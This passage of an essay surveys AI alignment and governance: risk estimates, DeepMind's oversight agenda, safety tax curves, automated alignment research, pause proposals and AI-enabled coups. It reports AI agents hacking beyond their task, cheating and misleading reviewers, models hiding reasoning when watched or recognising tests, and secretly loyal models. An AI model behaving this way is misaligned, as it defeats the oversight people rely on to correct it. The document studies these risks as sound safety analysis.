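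Developers mostly use two methods to instil values, and Pachocki sees a weakness in each. They can reward good behavior during training, which works well on average but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July followed a rule against manipulating people, but that restraint didn't extend to other actions outside their task. Developers can also train a model on material that encourages good behavior. But if they then push it hard enough towards very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves those goals.

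OpenAI's main check is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this check less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

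After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It found no single cause. It has since added tests for these behaviors, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also says biased reasoning has decreased over successive models.

Neither company gains much by making these admissions, so they are easier to believe than the companies' claims of improvement. The admissions suggest that checking is getting harder and that the failures of weaker systems don't reliably predict those of stronger ones. Recovery looks better so far, since people stopped the agents and the incidents led to new tests.

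### Carlsmith's estimate and its capability premises

Carlsmith gave his six premises these probabilities, each conditional on the premises before it.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that are skilled, make plans and understand power | 65% | AI may not progress that far |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised programs might do the same work |
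| 3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Tests may reveal most problems, and 50 years is a long time to solve them |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' damage | 65% | Smaller failures should have provoked a response by then |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
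| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems might create a good future anyway |

Multiplying the probabilities gives his estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. He later raised the total to more than 10 per cent without restating the six factors. Greater confidence that such systems will arrive can't easily explain the whole increase, because even certainty about premise 1 would bring their product to only 8 per cent.

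Changing only the capability premises, 1 and 5, and leaving Carlsmith's views about incentives, alignment and motives as they are, gives very different results.

| Premise 1 (the systems arrive) | Premise 5 (failures grow into disempowerment) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1% |

The last two rows describe people who agree that the systems are coming and are hard to align. They disagree only about whether such systems could overpower human institutions. Suppose a research programme would halve the probability of premise 3, from 0.40 to 0.20. It would remove about nine percentage points of risk under the 18 per cent estimate and half a point under the 1 per cent estimate, so the research is 18 times as valuable to someone who accepts the higher estimate.

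They should also disagree about when to do the research. Someone who puts premise 5 at 0.05 believes humanity would almost certainly recover from a trillion-dollar failure, so much of the research could be done afterward, with a real failure to study. Someone who puts it at 0.90 believes there would be very little chance of a second attempt, so the research has to be done before such a failure happens.

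Carlsmith warns that multiplying premises can mislead in several ways. Readers may find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. By premise 5, they should be picturing a world in which AI systems have already done enormous damage because the response to earlier warnings was inadequate. Readers who still have today's world in mind will probably choose too low a number. The total also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. Someone reluctant to go above 80 per cent on any premise can give a three-premise argument at most 51 per cent, and a ten-premise argument at most 11. Using fewer premises doesn't solve this, because it can hide steps that are all necessary. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he had chosen the numbers to be consistent, so this was not an independent check.

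The product is also a lower bound, since the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Another weakness of the calculation in the table is that the premises affect one another. A system capable enough to raise premise 5 to 0.90 would probably be harder to test, which would also raise premise 3, although it might frighten developers into taking more care.

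### What Google DeepMind's assumptions add and remove

Shah and colleagues propose a research agenda for preventing severe harm from AI systems as capable as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They base it on five assumptions about how AI will develop, each of which adds some work to the agenda and removes other work.

| Assumption | What it adds | What it removes or postpones |
|---|---|---|
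| AI companies keep using today's methods, which apply learning and search on a large scale | Judging what a trained system does, training it on cases where it fails, and monitoring it | Plans for AI built in some other way |
| Ability doesn't stop at the human level | AI systems that help people check other AI systems | Sole reliance on human supervisors |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | "Anytime" measures that a company can quickly add to its existing training | Theoretical work that may take many years |
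| AI could speed up AI research | AI help with safety research | Plans that give people plenty of time to react |
| Ability doesn't make large jumps unless the inputs do | Repeated tests as each generation improves | Protection against arbitrarily capable systems |

The assumption that AI capabilities won't stop at the human level explains the most distinctive part of the agenda. In chess, the best programs had reached a rating of 3643 by 2024, against a human record of 2882. At that gap, the program should score nearly 99 per cent against the best player in history. If AI systems outperform their supervisors this clearly in science or programming, a person reading their work will miss a lot. Shah and colleagues propose *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people see why an answer is good or bad. For example, two copies of a model might look for flaws in each other's answers and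 explain them to a human judge. A copy that slipped in a subtle error would risk being exposed by the other. The method could fail if the copies can cooperate against the judge.

Because training may still fail, the agenda has a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider. The developer limits what the model can access and monitors everything it does with programs that need little compute. These pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors that need more compute.

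On the three questions, Shah and colleagues concede that unaided people won't be able to check the most capable systems, and that waiting to recover from severe harm isn't acceptable. Their plan therefore relies on lessons carrying over from one generation of systems to the next. It can tolerate some surprises, provided these are rare, moderate in size and limited to a narrow ability. It can also tolerate fast progress, as long as progress stays in step with computing power and research effort, including research by AI. A jump straight from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete would very likely expose some major problem that they had not foreseen.

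They also describe what would follow if today's methods did not last. If progress stalls, much of their research loses its relevance, but so does the danger it addresses. If another method replaces today's, the danger would remain and they would have to rethink the plan from the beginning. The assumption about methods therefore matters much more in the second case.

The agenda postpones work on superintelligence because nobody yet knows which of its abilities would need new safeguards. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to be doing most safety research by the time superintelligence is close, with each aligned generation helping to align the next. They call this *bootstrapping*, and it works only if training produces models that are actually aligned. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but it can't make that model try its best to align its successor, and sabotaged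 research can be hard to spot.

They also left *goal drift* for later. In goal drift, a system learns so much while working that its goals change and its safety training no longer applies. In 2025 they thought models were too poor at learning on the spot for this to be a pressing problem, citing the first ARC-AGI benchmark among other tests. Models have since come close to a perfect score on that benchmark and, with retained reasoning, on ARC-AGI-3. Learning the rules of a short game is still far from changing one's goals, but the paper said that researchers should watch this ability to notice when the risk became more plausible, and by that standard goal drift deserves another look.

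### The shape of the safety tax

People who talk about "solving" alignment seem to imagine an effort that ends. Those who talk about a *safety tax*, a share of resources that goes to safety, seem to imagine one that goes on forever. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats both as special cases of a curve. For each level of capability, the curve gives the amount of safety work needed to avert the danger. If one measures both by what they cost, the safety tax at any point is

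safety tax = total safety investment needed ÷ total capability investment so far

Some problems are *once-and-done*. Builders who have found fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost, so the curve rises and then flattens. Others are *ongoing*. In computer security, new technology keeps creating new ways to attack, so the curve keeps climbing. Most problems have some of both, and Cotton-Barratt expects the typical tax to start low, rise to a peak and then settle at some long-run level. It starts low because weak technology needs few safeguards, and it falls after the peak because much of the safety research has already been done. At the peak, people have to do the research and put the safeguards in place at the same time.

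To see why the shape matters, suppose a developer always spends ten cents on safety for every dollar it spends on capability.

| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed | Safety tax needed | Spent at a steady 10% | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% | $10 billion | +$9 billion |
| $200 billion | $40 billion | 20% | $20 billion | −$20 billion |
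| $400 billion | $44 billion | 11% | $40 billion | −$4 billion |
| $800 billion | $48 billion | 6% | $80 billion | +$32 billion |

By the end, the developer has spent $32 billion more than necessary, yet it had half the safety work it needed during the most dangerous period. To get through that period safely, it could have spent less on later safeguards and done the research earlier, or stopped improving its systems at the $200 billion mark until the safety work had caught up. An ongoing problem would instead require permanent funding, because early research alone would not solve it.

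Cotton-Barratt thinks the difficulty of coordinating on enough safety work depends most on how high the safety tax peaks, followed by how sudden the peak is, how long it lasts and how high the tax is in the long run. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 per cent should be fairly easy to meet. A sharp peak is harder to handle than a gradual one, especially if a jump in capability means that almost all new work should go to safety. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

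An assumption about AI's capabilities is therefore also an assumption about how far along the curve we will go. Someone who expects AI to level off around human ability doesn't expect to reach Cotton-Barratt's peak, so they can reasonably be content with a modest tax. But if superintelligence arrives within a few years, we will have to get over the peak, and a low tax today isn't evidence that the peak will be low. The curve can also move. In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt argues that AI that automates research could change the conditions later systems encounter, so speeding up the most beneficial uses may be especially worthwhile.

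The main difficulty is that nobody knows the curve for AI. Cotton-Barratt allows for this by drawing several curves, one for each level of risk people might accept, and the curves lie far apart when the difficulty of the problem is uncertain. For some work the tax may even be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that GPT-4 was far more useful and far more aligned than the raw model OpenAI made it from. Companies will do that kind of work anyway, because customers pay for it. It is much less clear that they would get the same commercial benefit from detecting a model that behaves well only while it is weak.

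### Is it too early?

Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun's version of this objection is more technical. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the Financial Times that debating existential risk was very premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. On this view, engineers can't make a machine safe before they know roughly how it will work.

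Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would call it too soon to start working on the problem. He also disagreed with Ng's Mars comparison. AI companies are spending enormous sums to make their systems as capable as possible, which Russell thought was more like planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there.

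Russell is right that a distant date is no reason to wait if the work takes a long time. His analogies are weaker against LeCun, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and travellers to Mars know they will need air, but the design of a dangerous AI system may still be unknown. The value of research on present systems depends on whether a dangerous system will resemble them, which is the first of Google DeepMind's assumptions. If it will, the lessons carry over and the research isn't premature. If LeCun is right that large language models won't lead to such a system, much of that research may be wasted. But researchers would then have fewer relevant lessons to draw on when a dangerous system arrived, which is one of the conditions that make alignment hard to leave until later. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt particular research projects, but a weaker reason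 to put off alignment work altogether.

Ng objected partly on practical grounds, saying he could see no way to work on the problem productively. That point is weaker now, because researchers in 2026 have real cases of AI systems cheating, breaking out of tests and evading checks, and they can measure whether a fix works. Shah and colleagues partly accept the worry that alignment work is premature, so they postpone work on risks that no foreseeable AI capability would create. They also say that slower theoretical research is worth funding, though they leave it out of their own agenda.

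### Leaving the work to AI

Another reason for delay is that sufficiently capable AI could do alignment research much faster than people can. If so, money spent on human researchers now would buy far less research than the same money could buy in a few years. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026.

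The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. It then saw its own score and the other agents' scores and started again, repeating the cycle for up to 48 hours.

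The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.60 to 0.90 had closed 75 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 75 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero overall, which made it harder to win by improving on one test alone. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

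The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The repairs also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not affect how well they did.

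The contest favoured the agents. They could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't improve it. The agents' winning result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. They propose that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

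The repairs may also have had a small alignment tax of the ordinary, positive kind, in which alignment reduces capability. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the check on general abilities did not flag them, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance.

A second experiment came closer to what a company would need in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that model's alignment score to 65 per cent, using some 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is encouraging for bootstrapping, but both scores came from automated audits,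 which can miss serious misalignment.

Every task in the study had a score that a computer could calculate, so the answer to the first question was yes from the start. Chen and colleagues chose such tasks partly because they were safer to automate. When nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one, an automated researcher's mistakes or sabotage can go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues say their method doesn't solve the problem of failures that nobody has yet built a test for, or of failures that appear only after days of work. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

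Even on measurable tasks the agents sometimes cheated, and the monitors caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. None of the 39 produced a winning method. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence of what an agent determined to cheat could do.

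An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), addressed the problem of supervising models smarter than their supervisors. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic found that they outperformed human researchers. This problem is closer to the hard part of alignment. But somebody still had to score the agents' work to establish that result, and with a real superintelligence, the scoring would be the difficulty.

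AI can probably take over a good deal of alignment research soon, and it makes sense to leave it the failures that are already well measured. That makes other work more urgent, such as building tests for failures nobody has measured and finding ways to verify research that people can't easily judge. If these tests and methods are missing when automated researchers become much more capable, running more agents will mainly produce more results that nobody can trust.

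Pachocki has made a similar bet at OpenAI. He says the company could make its models better at research mathematics but is prioritising automated AI research and alignment research, which it considers more urgent. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for instance by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. That argument assumes the defending models are aligned, and Pachocki doesn't think alignment is close enough to being solved to rely on that. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share a safety standard.

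## When the assumption makes governance urgent

Pachocki's hope for voluntary slowdowns relies heavily on the restraint of companies that compete for the same customers. Governments may have to require what companies won't do on their own, and laws and treaties take years. Someone who expects very powerful AI could consider work on them urgent for any of three reasons. If nobody can align the system in time, governments have to postpone it. If it obeys perfectly, they have to worry about who gives the orders. And if it is so helpful that it could solve most of our problems, only the work that can't wait for its help is urgent.

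### Postponing what nobody can align

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history trying to solve alignment through mathematical research. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would now come before research, because MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the wrong hands.

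MIRI judged that alignment research was on course to finish well after AGI arrived, and that only a treaty could delay AGI. A treaty might also be late, but fear has sometimes made governments act quickly, and it doesn't speed up mathematical research in the same way. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

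Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system performs well, rather than writing its goals, and that nobody can tell from the numbers what it will pursue. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many descendants and so gave humans a taste for sugar and sex. Humans then invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would likewise stray from its training, towards ends that leave no room for humans, so people would have to get alignment right the first time.

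The comparison with evolution makes it plausible that training will miss its target, but not that it will miss badly enough to kill everyone. Dog breeders also select for behavior without understanding the brain, and they have produced animals that mostly like people because they check the results and select again. The argument depends on the claim that this kind of checking will fail once the AI is much smarter than the people training it. The evidence from 2026 suggests only that checking is getting harder, not that everyone is certain to die. But someone who puts the risk at one in ten could still want the delay.

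The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is severe. Nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, it would be illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods, and states would enforce the rules by force if everything else failed. The limit looks absurdly low next to the hundreds of thousands of chips in a large data centre. It makes more sense if better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would then need

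100,000 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 410 chips after five years

100,000 ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 2 chips after ten years

A fixed limit on chips therefore provides only a few years of delay unless research also slows down, so the treaty covers publications as well as hardware. The ban on publishing would be the hardest part to enforce and the hardest for a free country to accept.

### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees, from every leading American AI developer, called for something milder. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan read the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good remedy. They are unsure about these claims,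 but they think the United States should prepare now, choosing measures that would have little downside if the risks turned out to be overblown.

Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was too slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, thought the essay had a "pause-shaped hole" in it. Amodei partly addressed this gap on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each AI company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted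 "Dario is right".

Embedding evaluators is the only one of these steps that a company can take alone, and it doesn't slow anything down. It might make the other two steps checkable, which matters because a company won't hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are holding back too. METR's weeks at Anthropic suggest that evaluators can learn a lot this way, but also that the company can decide how much of it the public hears. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises the more basic problem that nobody can measure the frontier well enough to pace it, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. The discussion also concludes that none of these measures will last without legislation.

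There is a reason to be wary of Amodei in particular, because a slowdown that everyone observes tends to preserve the companies' order when it began, and Anthropic was near the front. President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. Some people with no commercial stake wanted to go further than Amodei. In the New York Times on 20 September, the columnist Ezra Klein called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists his appeal with several others, along with the economist Tyler Cowen's response two days later.

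The last of Christiano's three lectures, "Governing transformative AI", covered scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). He wants developers to slow down now until they have what they would need to slow down later, rather than halt until science has solved alignment. Gibbs quotes him explaining that slowing down means "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", and that people could go on using the models they have.

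Waiting for a clear warning before slowing down could leave too little time to act. Christiano thinks AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 18 months to secure the companies' computers, agree on a safety standard and give inspectors the power to apply it. If that work starts only when a clear warning comes, four months before the danger, it will finish 14 months too late. The warning may also be unclear. In the third lecture, Christiano pointed out that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants.

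His urgency comes from recent data. Infobae reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year ago and now do about 40 per cent. Over two months, he raised his estimate of the probability that AI progress would keep accelerating from one half to about two thirds, though he said he had low confidence in the data. Even so, his proposal depends less on these figures than MIRI's does. If he is wrong about the date, the world will have lost some months of progress but will have a way to slow AI development that it may need in 2035.

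### Enforcement, theft and rivals

Each company has a reason to wait for another to slow down first. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the case of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, which was expensive and, Rodriguez thinks, admirable. Outside testers then found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A law that binds every company would remove this excuse for relaxing them, at least within one country.

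A training run at the frontier is easier to find than a chemical weapons laboratory, which would help in enforcing such a law across borders. It needs many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a city. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Bourgon discusses chip tracking, training thresholds and inspections as ways to buy time, and what the world can learn from nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and germline engineering (making genetic changes that children inherit). These precedents are mixed. The nuclear treaties slowed the spread of the bomb, but nine countries have it. Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013 and went on using them. Restraint over editing human embryos has held up well, apart from a Chinese scientist who announced the birth of edited twins in 2018, but no company was giving up billions in revenue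 by abstaining. There would be better physical evidence for enforcing an AI agreement than there is for the germline rules, but the temptation to break it would be much stronger.

Theft is a more awkward objection to pausing. If a developer stops to study a dangerous model, a rival could steal the model and keep going, leaving the developer behind. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks the companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect both their models and their research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and an American company that saw its models going wrong would no longer feel free to slow down.

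A lead over rivals is worth much more to a developer that has dealt with security first. In a hypothetical case, a developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend the whole lead on safety. If spies have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the model each month, the chance that they still don't have it after nine months is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. If better security cuts the monthly risk to 1 per cent, that chance rises to 0.99⁹, or about 91 per cent.

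Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), accepts that model theft could matter a great deal. He thinks nobody can protect a model from a determined state once the model runs on the big commercial clouds, across a large fraction of the world's chips, though a company has some chance of protecting one it keeps to itself. But he also thinks people worry far too much that rivals will catch up on their own, even if the leading American companies paused for a long time. If he is right, the argument that "China will get there first" is mostly a reason to improve security. It is a much weaker reason to speed up, since going faster only produces more for a spy to steal.

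Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot keep releasing models, so a slowdown only in the United States would have limited effect. According to Gibbs, Christiano thinks it would be especially dangerous if the United States decided that continuing was unsafe after an adversary already had the important technology. American leaders would then have to choose between continuing development they think is dangerous and watching someone else continue it.

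The most detailed answer comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines his "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China that would prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040. Data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their methods, while those that serve customers could stay private. Several companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar levels. If the deal collapsed, each country could use kill switches to destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal began.

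The kill switches are the plan's cleverest and most worrying part. They remove most of what a country would gain by signing the deal, building more chips and then withdrawing. But they also let each country cripple the other's industry in a crisis, so each might fear that the other would strike first. A deal lasting until 2040 would also have to survive at least three American presidential elections, starting in 2028. But it would give alignment researchers about fourteen years, which no technical programme could.

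Pausing work on more powerful models could delay medical advances even if every country cooperates. A ChinaTalk panel discussed how an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. Rodriguez answered that the present models would keep running, and that people have barely begun to use them. That reduces the harm, but some patients would presumably still die waiting for a discovery that required a better model. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely should weigh those deaths heavily.

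### What governments had agreed

None of the autumn 2026 agreements on AI postponed anything. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred name for AI, and technology executives signed a separate accord, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The name formally applies even to an agency's chatbot. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Four days earlier, according to Axios, the United States had announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a government dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

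On 13 November the leaders of the European Union held their first summit devoted to AI, in Dublin. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's AI, was to tell the 27 leaders that he used to frighten people by saying AI might outsmart us within ten years, and that Christiano had now frightened him by talking about 18 months. Hinton shared the opening session with the head of Mistral, a French AI company, who was there to discuss competitiveness. Most leaders had come to talk about catching up with America and China. Even that effort was going slowly, because a plan for seven enormous AI data centres was stuck in an argument over the next budget.

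The American elections of November 2026 may have mattered more. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He cites polls in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if the rules slow development. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks a strong bill is unlikely to get that support at the present level of concern. He sees better prospects for laws forcing companies to protect their models from theft, and for tighter controls on exporting chips to China. These wouldn't directly slow anyone down, but they are the kind of restraint that Christiano wants in place first.

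A dialogue that began in September 2026 has barely started compared with a treaty that took eight years to negotiate. That should worry anyone who expects superintelligence by 2028, but it needn't worry someone who expects it in 2050.

### When the system obeys

Suppose alignment succeeds and AI systems do exactly what the people in charge of them intend. Bostrom thought a government would be less likely than an AI to use a decisive strategic advantage, partly because a government depends on its generals and voters. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought ask what happens when that dependence ends. Someone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey, officials to run the ministries and many others to keep quiet. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the officers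 refused and the coup collapsed within days.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could eliminate such refusals. In the most obvious, which they call *singular loyalty*, a head of state openly replaces soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems that answer only to him. Few of these systems would need weapons, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else dared to intervene.

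*Secret loyalty* is harder to detect, because somebody inside an AI company trains a model to serve him covertly while behaving normally in tests. If that model then helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them, and a few years later the loyalty may be present in systems the company has sold to the army. *Exclusive access* means that a small group has far better AI than anyone else, perhaps because it controls a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Even if no model has a hidden purpose, the group can put millions of copies to work on weapons, hacking, strategy and propaganda.

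AI also makes plots easier to keep secret, because it reduces the number of people who have to know. If a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If obedient AI systems replace all but ten of those people, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

Better alignment doesn't help against any of this. It makes a singularly loyal army more dependable, and a secret loyalty is itself successful alignment with the wrong person. Systems that do more than obey, and refuse orders to break the law no matter who gives them, would be a real safeguard. Davidson and colleagues want this for military AI in particular. But someone has to build in the refusals, and someone else has to be able to check that they are still there. A would-be dictator who controlled both jobs could remove the refusals, so whether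 the safeguard survives depends on institutions.

Their remedies follow from the three mechanisms. They propose that governments and companies set rules against using AI for a coup, let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, protect models from tampering, and share the most powerful capabilities among several bodies that can watch each other. A legislature, for instance, might have the same AI systems as the executive it oversees. The last remedy conflicts with ordinary safety practice. A company that withholds a model because it is too good at hacking protects the public from hackers but also keeps exclusive access to the model.

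This danger assumes less capable AI than an AI takeover does. A president already has the money, army and legal standing that an AI system would have to acquire, and may need only enough loyal machines to replace the people who would refuse. The capability could therefore arrive earlier, and there could be less time for a remedy. The danger does require that armed forces or ministries come to depend on AI, and armies usually buy equipment slowly, which is a reason for some calm about the date. There is also reason to write the rules before the procurement contracts, because a ministry will find it much easier to demand a safeguard from a supplier than to add one to a fleet it already depends on.

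In the interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira presents Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to start teaching public policy at Harvard, as fairly unworried about extinction by a rogue superintelligence and much more worried about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI. Casper supports a pause, but he would also stop research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. This position makes more sense if, as he suspects, the ceiling on intelligence may not be very high. If no AI could overpower humanity, alignment mainly makes AI a more effective tool for its owners. But if an AI could, stopping alignment research would remove the danger of companies having that tool by making a worse danger, a rogue superintelligence, more likely.

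### When the system helps

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that some problems can't wait for superintelligence, even on the most hopeful assumption, under which it would seem sensible to leave most hard problems to it. That assumption is that superintelligence arrives, does what people want and is available to more than a few of them.

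One thought experiment squeezes all the discoveries of the century after 1925 into ten years. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Human thinking would not speed up along with technology, and institutions can be even slower than individuals. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration had to announce its advisory meetings 15 days ahead, and it held its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine nearly a month after the trial results were out.

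MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of progress in less than a decade, because the world's total research effort would grow so much faster. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work, so once the two are about equal, the total will start to grow at nearly AI's rate.

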